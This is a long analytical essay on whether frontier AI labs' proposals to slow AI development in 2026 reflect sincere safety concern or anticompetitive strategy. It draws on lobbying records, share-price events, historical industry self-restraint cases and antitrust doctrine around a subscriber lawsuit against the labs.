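Anthropic later backed SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois, which all require large developers to be more open about safety, according to The Decoder. Its support is slight evidence that its warnings are sincere, since these laws limit what Anthropic can keep private. But they place little burden on it and would not stop a dangerous model, so a company seeking a good reputation would probably have supported them too.

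Anthropic's draft federal bill of October 2026 would override state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Those are the main subjects of the state laws Anthropic had backed. In June the company wrote that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law", so whether it broke its word depends on whether the draft counts as strong.

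Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, first called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than a competing House bill, the FRONTIER Act. By 30 November he was much harsher, writing that the draft was the only federal bill Anthropic had supported and that it did none of the sensible things in Amodei's new essay. That goes too far, because the draft requires testing and independent evaluation, which are also in the essay. But it has no speed limit, and only a judge could suspend a model, at the Commerce Department's request.

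Anthropic had a clear commercial reason to want a judge involved. CNA reports that in June the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. The draft is fairly good evidence that Anthropic protects its own interests when it writes legislation. The draft fits the fear of weak regulation better than it fits Sacks's fear of a new agency that delays everyone.

Amodei has since promised to make passing his five principles into law, with states largely free to go further, one of his top priorities. Bullock proposes testing this by writing such a bill and seeing whether Anthropic publicly supports it. If Anthropic also lobbied hard for the bill, that would be better evidence of its motives than either of Amodei's essays.

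OpenAI has changed its position more often. Brennan and colleagues note that by June 2025 it had proposed making federal requirements for AI companies entirely voluntary. On 9 September 2026 it called for mandatory national rules and endorsed four California bills in an essay, "The AI Policy Window Is Open. We Need to Act." By the end of November its plan for superintelligence relied on industry standards again. The July attack may well have changed some minds at OpenAI. But this record is more likely from a company that adjusts its position to current politics than from one with a settled view, so it moderately favours the strategic reading.

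How much a lab spends on lobbying is much weaker evidence of self-interest than what it lobbies for. Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). But Congress was considering many more AI bills by then, and any large AI company would have wanted to influence them.

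### Political money on both sides

In August 2025 Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a network of political groups with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. In February 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

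If the leading labs had been following a common plan to win protective regulation, Brockman would not have paid to defeat it. The spending is strong evidence against such a plan before September 2026, but weak evidence about what the labs have wanted since. It also doesn't establish why Anthropic gave the money, because a company could support candidates who favour stricter rules whether it wanted safety or an entry barrier.

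### Costs that Anthropic has borne alone

Amodei claims that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue, or much of its lead, for its mission. Its delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model is the clearest recent example. Freedom Bunker reports that the company has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. By Sacks's September test, this should count in Anthropic's favour, because the company slowed down without waiting for a law or an antitrust waiver.

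An expensive action is good evidence that a company is sincere only if an insincere company would not pay for it. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. If the delay costs it a tenth of six weeks' revenue, it loses about $0.8 billion. The stock market valued the company at about $1.42 trillion on 30 November, so a law that raised its value by 1% would be worth about $14 billion to shareholders. If the delay made such a law 10 percentage points more likely, the average gain would be $1.4 billion, so an insincere company would also be willing to lose the $0.8 billion.

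The same calculation gives a different result if the delay makes Anthropic lose its lead. Permanently losing 1% of its value would cost it $14 billion, and few cynics would accept that loss for a 10% better chance of gaining the same amount. Outsiders can't tell which figure is closer to the truth, and people inside the company may not know either.

Il Foglio offers a strategic explanation for such voluntary steps. A burden puts Anthropic at a disadvantage if no other company bears it, but it can become an advantage if the government then imposes it on less prepared competitors. Amodei did announce the delay in the same essay in which he asked Congress for a law. But he also had a good safety reason to combine them, because one lab's delay does little to slow the industry.

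Anthropic's earlier promises are a reason for caution. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth safety level by the time its models reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections without the detailed definition, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. The company replied that it had revised the policy in October 2024. Semafor reported that in February 2026 Anthropic also dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A delay that has already started is better evidence than a promise, since Anthropic can't recover the lost weeks, but this delay supports the sincere reading only modestly. The evidence would be much stronger if Anthropic missed its safety targets in January and extended the delay while rivals moved ahead.

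### The timing of the stock-market listings

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81 billion, about ten weeks after the first pacing essay. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, calls the listing the culmination of a campaign to amplify fear and rig the industry's rules. A company about to sell shares has a reason to warn about its products, since warnings can advertise how powerful they are. But it also has a reason not to tell investors that it may hold those products back.

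The July attack on Hugging Face is another obvious explanation for the timing of the September essay. The second essay came out 11 days after the listing, too late to raise the price at which Anthropic sold its shares. But existing shareholders still had an interest in the share price. They could not sell until the lock-up ended on 15 December, when up to 303 million more shares could start trading, according to *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026). At the closing price on 30 November, those shares were worth about $32 billion.

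So the dates hardly favour either reading. The decision to list at all gives some support to Karpf's view that Amodei puts commerce first. But Amodei also argues that a lab has more influence over others' safety practices when it leads, and someone who believed that would want money to keep the lead.

OpenAI has postponed its stock market listing until next year and cites safety among its reasons. The American Conservative suspects that OpenAI's growing losses are the real cause. Either reason, or both, could plausibly explain the delay, so it is very weak evidence of how sincerely OpenAI worries about AI.

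### Why the share price can't reveal a motive

Anthropic's shares rose early on 30 November, the day of Amodei's second essay, and kept climbing. According to Times Leader's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, they closed up 15.9% at $106.45, which added about $190 billion to the company's value. A critic might conclude that investors expected a profitable slowdown and that Amodei had planned it.

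But a lot else happened that day. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026) mentions speculation that November revenue had beaten expectations, reports of a coming encryption announcement, and the MSCI inclusion that forced index funds to buy. AI stocks were also recovering generally, according to finanzen.at's *Why Anthropic Stock Is Up Today* (2026). MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up* lists revenue and the index inclusion as good news for the shares and the training delay as neutral.

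Economists try to separate such causes with an event study. They estimate how much a share's price would have changed without the news, usually from its past behaviour and the movement of the whole market, and subtract that from the actual change. Anthropic's shares had been trading for only seven days, and they had lost 26.5% in the first four days after the listing, an average of about 7% a day. Nobody can say with any confidence what the shares would have done without the essay, because their trading history was so short and the swings so large.

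Suppose a better study showed that the delay alone had raised the price by 5%. Investors might have expected rival labs to slow down as well, which would fit the cartel theory. They might equally have thought that a more secure model would sell better, or that the delay made an expensive accident less likely. An event study could test the first explanation by checking whether shares in other AI developers also rose on the news, as they should have if investors expected less competition. The effect would be hard to detect, though, in companies as large as Google and Meta.

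Even that would show only what investors expected. A drug company's shares may rise when it recalls a dangerous medicine, because investors had feared a worse scandal, but that doesn't mean it ordered the recall to lift them. The price move on 30 November therefore doesn't support either reading of Amodei's motives. Emails and minutes from the weeks before Anthropic decided on the delay would be far better evidence, especially if they showed whether executives were discussing security problems or the effect on Congress. The consumers suing the labs could get some of these documents if a judge lets their case go ahead.

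## What happened when other industries restrained themselves for the public good

Outsiders can rarely prove why a company wants an agreement, but they can look at what companies have done with similar agreements. American nuclear operators made their plants safer by inspecting one another. Cigarette companies signed a settlement that both reduced smoking and protected their profits. German carmakers paid large fines for agreeing not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

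### American carmakers and smog

In the 1950s, car exhaust was badly polluting the air in Los Angeles, and the American carmakers said they would work on the problem together. In 1955 they signed an agreement through their trade association that let each company use the others' pollution-control patents royalty-free. They had no antitrust exemption, but the federal government encouraged them to cooperate, according to Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy*.

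In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and the Automobile Manufacturers Association. It alleged that since 1953 they had used their joint work on pollution controls to delay introducing them. According to the complaint, they had agreed to install new devices only on a common date, not to publicize their individual progress and not to compete for outsiders' patents.

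Such an agreement can be profitable for carmakers even if it doesn't affect car prices. Few drivers will pay extra for a car that pollutes less, so a carmaker gains little by being the first to install a pollution-control device. But once one company has installed it, regulators know that it works and can require every company to do the same. Each carmaker is therefore better off if no company installs it.

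Events in California fit this explanation. A 1960 state law required exhaust-control devices on new cars once the state had approved at least two. The carmakers said they could not have devices ready before the 1967 models. In June 1964 the state approved four devices from outside manufacturers, and within months the carmakers announced they could fit their own to the 1966 models. This suggests they had been delaying the devices by about a year.

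No court ever measured the delay or its effect on car prices. A grand jury investigated for 18 months without indicting anyone, according to *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (C.D. Cal. 1970). The government and the companies then negotiated for eight months and settled in October 1969. The companies admitted nothing and paid no fine. Several states and cities tried to block the settlement because a judgment against the companies would have helped their own claims for damages, but the judge refused to let them join the case. In a later group of private suits, *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, the plaintiffs conceded they were not trying to prove any specific delay.

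The settlement barred the companies from sharing confidential information about their pollution controls and from presenting a united front to regulators, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). The district court's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) relaxed some of these terms and explicitly allowed the carmakers to do joint research. It still banned agreements to delay installation, and it required the carmakers to license their older shared patents free to anyone who asked. The judgment expired five years later.

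### German carmakers and diesel exhaust

Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Carmakers can remove most of these gases by spraying a fluid called AdBlue into the exhaust. A bigger AdBlue tank lets a car clean its exhaust more thoroughly between refills, but it takes up boot space.

Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group worked together on exhaust-cleaning systems, which was lawful in itself. But between June 2009 and October 2014 they also coordinated the size of the systems' tanks and the distance a car could travel between tank refills, according to a letter from the European Commission's competition department, *Case AT.40178* (2021). Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's antitrust chief, said in DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021) that the companies had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required. The agreement made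 it less likely that one of them would use that technology and outdo the others.

*Colluding against Environmental Regulation* (Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses European car sales and road tests from 2007 to 2018 to estimate the effects of carmakers' collusion. On the road, more than 70% of diesels broke the nitrogen oxide limit, and average emissions were three times the limit. The average tank for exhaust-cleaning fluid held 16 litres, 13 litres less than a car needed to comply.

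A company that breaks a pollution rule alone can take customers from rivals that obey it. The economists argue that the carmakers acted together anyway because this made punishment less likely or less severe. A government may hesitate to punish a whole industry that employs many of its citizens. A competitor that is also breaking the rules has little reason to report the others, and a small tank attracts less suspicion if every carmaker uses one. The economists estimate that coordination lowered the carmakers' expected penalties by at least €69–345 million.

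The agreement gave car buyers more boot space and cheaper cars. But the extra pollution outweighed the gains to buyers and manufacturers, and society as a whole lost between €1.57 billion and €5.57 billion. The range is wide because nobody knows what the carmakers would have done separately. In one of the economists' scenarios the whole industry would have obeyed the limit, while in another it would still have broken the limit, but by less.

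The estimate also covers illegal emissions on the road, which were not part of the Commission's case. That case concerned competition to do better than the law required. In the BMW press release *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers*, Rebstock writes that the Commission found no sign that the companies had colluded over software to cheat emissions tests. BMW says it discussed the tanks openly with oil companies and trade associations, and fitted larger tanks than the working groups had agreed. If it did, it did not keep to the agreement. The Commission did not need to show that every company had kept to it, because it considered such an agreement capable of restricting competition by its very nature.

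The fines came to about €875 million, according to EUbusiness' *EU fines Daimler, VW EUR 875m for colluding on emissions cleaning* (2021). Volkswagen paid €502.3 million and BMW €372.8 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million by revealing the cartel. Reed Smith's *EC imposes 875 million cartel fine on car manufacturers* (2021) explains that the Commission cut every fine by 20% because it had never treated collusion on technical development as a cartel.

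Alé-Chilet and colleagues put the fine at €2.7 billion and consider it large enough to make up for the harm. The three companies would have owed roughly that much without the reductions for novelty, settling and helping the investigation. They actually paid €875 million, little more than half of the lowest estimate of the harm.

There is no evidence that the carmakers' cooperation spread to prices, which economists fear can happen when competitors agree on development. South Korea fined the German carmakers in 2023 over the same kind of technology, but *A Price-Regression Test of Collusive Conduct* (2025) tested and rejected the hypothesis that they had also colluded on prices there. This is only modestly reassuring about AI, because the German working group consisted of engineers who had nothing to do with pricing, while chief executives have been leading the public discussion of an AI slowdown.

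The Commission's competition department also listed kinds of cooperation that it saw no reason to investigate further:

| What the carmakers did together | Why the department did not object |
|---|---|
| Standardised the opening for refilling AdBlue | Drivers could use any pump or bottle, and cars could clean exhaust just as well |
| Set quality requirements for parts | The requirements were minimums, and each company could demand more |
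| Focused joint development on liquid systems | Each company could still develop other technologies |
| Discussed a supply network for AdBlue | The companies needed one, provided they shared only anonymous, combined data on demand |
| Prepared common positions on new laws | They could try to influence legislation, but not use the talks to coordinate in the market |

Frontier labs could agree on a minimum set of safety tests and leave each lab free to test more. If they instead agreed that nobody would do more than the minimum, they would be repeating what the carmakers did. In September 2026, the French technology site Clubic compared the emissions cartel with the labs' proposals. It reported a warning from Roger Alford, a former senior official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, that a joint decision not to adopt safety measures could expose the labs to charges of manipulating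 quality.

Carmakers have since got into similar trouble. The UK government's *Anti-competitive conduct in relation to vehicle recycling and advertising of recycling-related features* (2025) concerns another environmental quality on which manufacturers might have competed.

### The industry codes of the Great Depression

The National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 went much further than any exemption the labs have asked for. President Franklin Roosevelt believed too much competition had driven down prices and wages, which left people with less to spend. The Act suspended antitrust law for industries that adopted a "code of fair competition". Roosevelt would approve a code only if the industry raised wages and accepted collective bargaining with an independent union.

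By 1934 more than 500 industries, employing nearly 80% of private nonfarm workers, had codes, according to *New Deal Policies and the Persistence of the Great Depression* (Cole and Ohanian, 2004). Minimum prices were the most common restriction. Some codes also limited production or investment in new plant, which made it harder for small companies to grow. In 1934 a review board under the lawyer Clarence Darrow reported that the codes were helping large companies at the expense of small ones.

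Many codes required companies to announce price cuts in advance and then wait before making them. The code authority told the company's competitors, who could use the waiting period to talk it out of the cut. A pause agreement could create the same opportunity if it made labs tell each other about new models before release. A lab could instead report a dangerous capability to an independent evaluator, without telling its competitors the model's price or release date.

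Wages and prices rose in the industries that had codes but not in those without them. Real wages in manufacturing rose from about 3% above their long-term trend in 1933 to 11% above it in 1934. Roosevelt had promised a recovery, but output per adult, which was 39% below trend in 1933, was still 27% below in 1939. Cole and Ohanian modelled the economy with and without the New Deal's cartel and labour policies, and concluded that these policies explained about 60% of the shortfall. Applied to 1939, that would be about 16 of the 27 percentage points.

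The Supreme Court struck down the Act in May 1935 because it gave away too much of Congress's power to make laws, but the collusion didn't stop. Over the next year, steel companies submitted identical bids to the Interior Department 257 times. Their prices were about 50% higher than foreign ones, so the department ordered German steel. Roosevelt cancelled the order under pressure from the steel companies and their union. The Justice Department started an average of 6.5 antitrust cases a year between 1935 and 1938, about half its rate in the 1920s. It did not enforce the law vigorously again until around 1940.

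The 60% estimate includes more than the harm from suspending antitrust law. The policies allowed companies to collude in return for paying high wages, and Cole and Ohanian wrote in the working version of their paper that linking collusion to wages did more damage than the collusion itself. Most of the period they studied also came after the Act ended, when a new labour law was strengthening unions.

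Other economists dispute whether the policies slowed the recovery. Gauti Eggertsson argued in *Was the New Deal Contractionary?* (2012) that the codes helped because they led people to expect higher prices, which gave them a reason to spend sooner at a time when interest rates were close to zero and prices had been falling. Christina Romer emphasised in *What Ended the Great Depression?* (1992) that output grew by about 8% a year between 1933 and 1937, and attributed most of this to growth in the money supply. Cole and Ohanian reply that productivity had recovered and the banks had stabilised, so the economy should have grown even faster.

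Cole and Ohanian's *The Impact of Cartelization, Money, and Productivity Shocks* found that cartel policies also explained most of the Depression in Germany, Italy and Australia, and little of it in countries that did not adopt them. But many cartel policies are equivalent to a tax on labour in the paper's model, so some of the effect it attributes to cartels could have come from something else that discouraged hiring.

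The case is stronger evidence about how an exemption ends than about how much harm it does. Congress meant the Act as an emergency measure, but after it ended, the steel companies continued the practices they had adopted under it, and the government let them.

### The tobacco settlement

In June 1997 the big American cigarette companies and a group of state attorneys general agreed on a plan to settle the states' lawsuits over the cost of treating smokers. The plan included an antitrust exemption and needed approval from Congress. The Federal Trade Commission warned that the companies might use the exemption to raise prices by more than the settlement cost them. Congress did not pass the plan, and in November 1998 the four largest companies settled with 46 states without an exemption.

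The tobacco companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and to restrict their advertising, especially to young people. The settlement based each year's payments on current cigarette sales. In *The Tobacco Deal* (1998), which analysed the 1997 plan, Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer had explained that a payment on each pack, unlike a fixed sum for past wrongs, works like a tax that the company can pass on to smokers. They concluded that the companies would settle their lawsuits cheaply, the states would collect the tax, and smokers would pay it.

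The companies still had to worry about competitors that had not signed and could sell cigarettes without making the payments. The settlement dealt with these competitors in two ways.

Under the 1998 tobacco settlement, small companies that joined within 90 days paid nothing on sales up to their 1998 market share or 125% of their 1997 share, whichever was higher. Suppose the payment was 40 cents a pack and a small company had sold 200 million packs in 1997. If the size of the market stayed the same, the company could sell 250 million packs a year without paying, which would save it up to $100 million. But it would owe 40 cents on every pack above that, so it had little reason to cut its prices and grow.

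The settlement also gave the states a reason to act against companies that refused to join, in effect enforcing terms that the signing companies had written for their competitors. If the signing companies lost more than two percentage points of market share, they could reduce their payments by 3% for each further point. A state could avoid losing this money by making the outsiders deposit a similar amount per pack in escrow for 25 years, in case the state later won a lawsuit against them.

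On the day of the settlement, the two largest companies raised their wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack. The higher prices attracted new companies. Companies outside the settlement grew from less than 1% of the market in 1997 to about 8% in 2003, helped by a flaw in the escrow laws that let those selling in only a few states get most of their deposits back. At 8%, the settling companies' payments to the states could fall by about 18%, and the states began to correct the flaw.

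Frank Sloan, Carrie Mathews and Justin Trogdon found in *Impacts of the Master Settlement Agreement on the tobacco industry* (2004) that tobacco companies' domestic revenues and profits rose after the settlement, though the largest companies lost market share. The companies' stocks also outperformed the stock market.

The share of American high school students who smoked also fell, from about 36% in 1997 to 22% in 2003. State taxes were rising over the same period, so the settlement doesn't explain the whole drop. But it did pay for a national anti-smoking campaign, which Matthew Farrelly and colleagues (2005) credited with about 22% of the decline in youth smoking between 1999 and 2002.

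A cigarette wholesaler sued, alleging that the tobacco companies' settlement with state governments had created a cartel. In *A.D. Bedell v. Philip Morris* (2001), a federal appeals court agreed that the complaint described a cartel but ruled for the companies. It treated the settlement as petitioning the government, which the Noerr-Pennington doctrine protects from antitrust liability. The settlement remains in force.

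This is probably the closest of the five cases to an AI pause, because higher prices and lower sales served both the public purpose and the companies. An ordinary tax on every pack would also have discouraged smoking, but without the special discount for companies that stayed small, which protected the larger ones from competition.

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards for running reactors safely and to check that members met them. Every company that ran a nuclear plant joined. INPO had no antitrust exemption, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, kept all its powers.

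Teams of inspectors, including staff from other utilities, visit each plant about every two years and grade it from 1 to 5. The chief executives learn each other's grades at a private meeting, so a bad grade embarrasses a chief executive in front of peers. The industry's insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums.

A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns per year of operation in 1980 and none by 2000. Over the same period, the plants' output rose from less than 60% of capacity to almost 90%, because a plant that runs safely shuts down less often.

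INPO doesn't deserve all the credit for this, because the federal regulator also became stricter after 1979. INPO also needed the regulator's help. Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how INPO spent years criticising the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania without much success. In 1987 the regulator found operators asleep in the control room and closed the plant. INPO then pressured the owner's board, and the company's top executives left. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid, which INPO and the regulator had both missed.

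INPO gave its members little opportunity to collude, partly because the utilities hardly competed. Most were local monopolies in 1979, and state commissions set their prices. The utilities also had a strong reason to want each other's plants to be safe, since a serious accident anywhere might have closed them all. Frontier labs compete for customers, so they have much more to gain from an agreement not to compete.

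But the lack of competition is only part of the explanation. From the late 1990s, about half of American reactors passed to companies that sold power in competitive markets. Catherine Hausman found in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) that safety did not get worse at those plants and by some measures improved. INPO kept inspecting them, and this didn't restrain competition because INPO told members how to run a reactor, not how much electricity to sell or when to build another plant.

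AI labs could copy INPO's peer reviews by grading each other's security and monitoring. But INPO offers no precedent for limiting the pace of AI development, because nuclear operators never agreed to produce less.

### Which features went with abuse

Five selected cases aren't enough to estimate how often joint restraint for a good cause turns into a cartel. Much of the evidence comes from lawsuits, so arrangements that worked quietly and cartels that nobody caught are less likely to appear. None of the cases involved a danger like the one Amodei describes. The closest is a reactor accident, which would have harmed a region rather than threatened everyone. If the labs are right about the danger, the public might reasonably accept a settlement as profitable for the labs as the cigarette settlement was for the tobacco companies.

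| Case | What the companies controlled | What outsiders could see | Who supervised | Companies outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American carmakers | When to install pollution controls (alleged) | Little | Nobody | Device makers tried to sell to the carmakers |
| German carmakers | Tank size, and so how well cars cleaned exhaust | That they were cooperating, but not all they agreed | Nobody | Other carmakers could choose their own tanks |
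| Depression codes | Prices, production and investment | The written codes | The president approved codes that industries helped run | Had to obey their industry's code |
| Cigarette companies | Payments per pack and terms for competitors | The whole settlement | States that shared the revenue | Had to join or pay into escrow |
| Nuclear operators | How to run plants safely | Very little | An independent federal regulator | None |

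Control over output or quality fits the pattern best, since it appears in the four cases where companies abused their cooperation or were accused of it, and not in the nuclear case. Any pause agreement therefore risks similar abuse, because a pause has to restrict development to work. An exchange of safety research would not carry this risk.

Secrecy is a less reliable sign of harm. Anyone could read the tobacco settlement and the Depression codes, while INPO has always kept its plant grades from the public. A campaign group sued in the 1980s for INPO reports that the regulator held, and eventually lost. So publishing a pause agreement would not make it harmless. In the two car cases, carmakers did harm by hiding how much cleaner their cars could be, because regulators can't easily require technology they don't know is ready. Labs could do similar harm by agreeing to hide which safety measures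 were practical.

Supervision helped only when the supervisor was independent and had the power to act. The nuclear regulator could close a plant regardless of what the other operators thought. The president had to approve the Depression codes, but there were hundreds of them, and he relied heavily on the industries. The states that supervised the tobacco settlement lost money when the big companies lost customers. An AI regulator funded by fees from the leading labs might come to protect those labs in the same way.

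The terms that agreements set for outside companies did the most damage when the companies inside could write them and a government enforced them. The cigarette companies would probably have lost more of the market without the states' help. In California, by contrast, outside manufacturers could develop pollution controls and submit them to the state for approval, which showed that the carmakers had been delaying. A competing AI lab could likewise show that the leading labs' safety standard was weak by releasing a capable model with better safeguards, but only if the agreement left it free to do so.

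Enforcement was slow in the two car cases, as it had been for Hydrolevel and Indian Head, and the cars involved had been polluting for years by the time the authorities acted. The Justice Department sued the American carmakers 16 years after the alleged delays began, and the Commission fined the German ones seven years after their agreement ended.

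## How courts would tell a safety agreement from a cartel

Four AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The Justice Department took 16 years to sue the American carmakers. If the subscribers' case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, goes far enough, a judge will have to decide whether competitors may agree on how fast AI improves.

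### What the subscribers allege

Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent everyone in the country who does. They allege that the four companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, and that paid subscriptions are now worth less as a result. Stan reports that the plaintiffs want an injunction, a jury trial and three times their losses.

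Plaintiffs in a cartel case usually look for secret meetings. These have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They rely on public statements and press reports, and say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The main events are:

- **July:** Senior employees of several labs sign the "Pacing the Frontier" statement, which mentions "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.
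- **12 September:** Amodei publishes his essay, which the plaintiffs treat as the offer. Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorse it the same day, which the plaintiffs treat as acceptance.
- **14 September:** Altman says OpenAI does not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation.
- **15 September:** Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirms that the company has been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

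Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver, but none exists. The plaintiffs argue that the request shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without a waiver shows intent.

The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are false. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies control its safety. The plaintiffs accept that a lab may slow down on its own, and that labs may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. But they argue, in a passage quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, that antitrust law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". They could therefore win even if the jury believed everything in Amodei's essay.

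### SpaceXAI's attempt to leave the case

SpaceXAI asked the court to separate it from the other defendants and tried to invoke arbitration, which would move the dispute to a private arbitrator. The plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October, Koenig (2026) reported. By 16 November the judge had refused to separate the company, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). That refusal does not by itself decide whether any subscriber must arbitrate. News reports up to early December mention no ruling on whether the complaint states a valid antitrust claim.

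Arbitration clauses could matter more to consumer lawsuits over a pause than any argument about AI. In *American Express v. Italian Colors* (2013), merchants had agreed to arbitrate their disputes one at a time. Proving their antitrust claim required an expert study that would cost at least several hundred thousand dollars, but no single merchant could recover more than $38,549. The Supreme Court enforced the agreement anyway. Someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot has even less reason to pursue a claim alone. If all the labs could hold subscribers to similar terms, consumer lawsuits would hardly deter an illegal pause.

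The plaintiffs might also avoid arbitration and still lose. In a separate suit, ChatGPT users accused Microsoft of undermining OpenAI by forcing it to use only Microsoft's cloud computing. A California federal judge refused to send the claims to arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. That case concerned a supplier's terms for its customer, so it is a poor guide to how a judge will treat an alleged agreement among rivals.

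### Whether the labs agreed to anything

Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers alleged that regional telephone companies had conspired to stay out of each other's territories. The Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed because each company had its own reasons not to expand. Since then, plaintiffs who allege parallel conduct have also had to allege facts that make an agreement plausible.

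An agreement doesn't have to be signed or even discussed. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors and asked them to impose minimum ticket prices on competing cinemas. Each letter named all eight, so every distributor knew the others had received the same request. The distributors largely went along, and the Court held that knowingly joining the plan was enough for a conspiracy. Amodei's essay is a similar invitation, since it openly proposes that the leading companies act together.

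Public invitations to collude have also failed to prove an agreement. In October 2008 the head of the airline AirTran told analysts on a public call that it would consider charging for a first checked bag but preferred to follow rather than lead. Delta announced a $15 fee about two weeks later, and AirTran followed within days. Passengers sued in 2009, and their case survived the first motion to dismiss. In 2017 the judge ruled for the airlines because the evidence fitted independent decisions as well as a conspiracy.

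The replies to Amodei are vaguer than the airlines' fees. In his post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), Altman made only one specific promise, to admit independent evaluators, which does not restrict output. Musk's "Dario is right" contained no promise. In *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984), the Supreme Court said plaintiffs must prove "a conscious commitment to a common scheme". The posts give no pace, date or model, so it is hard to find a scheme in them, and the labs kept releasing better models all autumn.

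The private talks could hurt the labs more. If the labs discussed how to test models or report incidents, they probably broke no law. Álvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, and Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, both say companies need no exemption to work together on safety, according to Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (2026). If the labs told each other when they planned to release models, or how much computing they would use, it becomes much easier to believe they had an agreement. The plaintiffs can demand records of the talks only if their claim survives a motion to dismiss. Lehane's statement named Anthropic and Google DeepMind as OpenAI's partners, so the case against SpaceXAI depends more on Musk's three words.

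Courts are also suspicious when a company does something that would make sense only if its competitors did the same. The plaintiffs could cite Anthropic's share prospectus, which, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, indicates that the company will accept embedded evaluators on its own but considers the rest of pacing useless unless the whole industry joins. A jury might wonder why a company with that view would slow down without some assurance from its rivals. But the known training delays are poor evidence of an agreement among four companies, because they involve only two, which acted months apart. OpenAI paused part of its training and its work on the Astra model in response to the July attack, as Holland & Knight note, before Amodei published his first essay. Anthropic announced its own delay only at the end of November.

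The waiver request seems even weaker as evidence, because a company with careful lawyers would ask for one even if it weren't planning a cartel. The July statement asked the government for help, so under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine it isn't illegal in itself. But the Court said in *Pennington* that a judge may still admit lobbying as evidence of the purpose of other conduct, so a jury might hear about the statement.

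### Whether the slowdown serves a joint project

If the plaintiffs prove an agreement, its legality may depend on whether the slowdown is a naked restraint or an ancillary one. Clubic reports that John Bergmayer, a lawyer at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, thinks the labs have put themselves in a difficult position by the way they describe their plan. Antitrust economists first ask whether an agreement reduces output. Bergmayer says the labs could have stressed that they were developing safety protocols together and that slower releases were only a consequence.

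Holland & Knight similarly advises that companies that say they will jointly invest in safety research, while each sets its own timetable, look very different to a court from companies that say they will slow down together. This advice is sound if the joint work is real, but following it would not protect a protocol that only delayed new models.

David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, is far more favourable to the labs. He argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and promote competition, and that the ancillary restraints doctrine protects them. His claim about output makes sense over a long enough period. Suppose a pause reduces the AI industry's output by 10% for one year, and a disaster would halve it for ten years. The disaster would destroy five years' worth of output, so a pause that lowers the probability of disaster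 by more than two percentage points raises expected output.

But no court has a reliable way to measure that probability. Lawrence's argument also requires the pause to be ancillary to a joint project. Labs that stop training until the containment system they are building together works have such a project, but labs that simply stop do not, even if stopping is wise. According to Legal 500, the law firm Vinson & Elkins considers joint safety tests and sharing information about threats lawful. The firm calls the rule of reason a fragile basis for an agreement to slow innovation, because a deal among rivals to produce less is close to the core of what antitrust law forbids.

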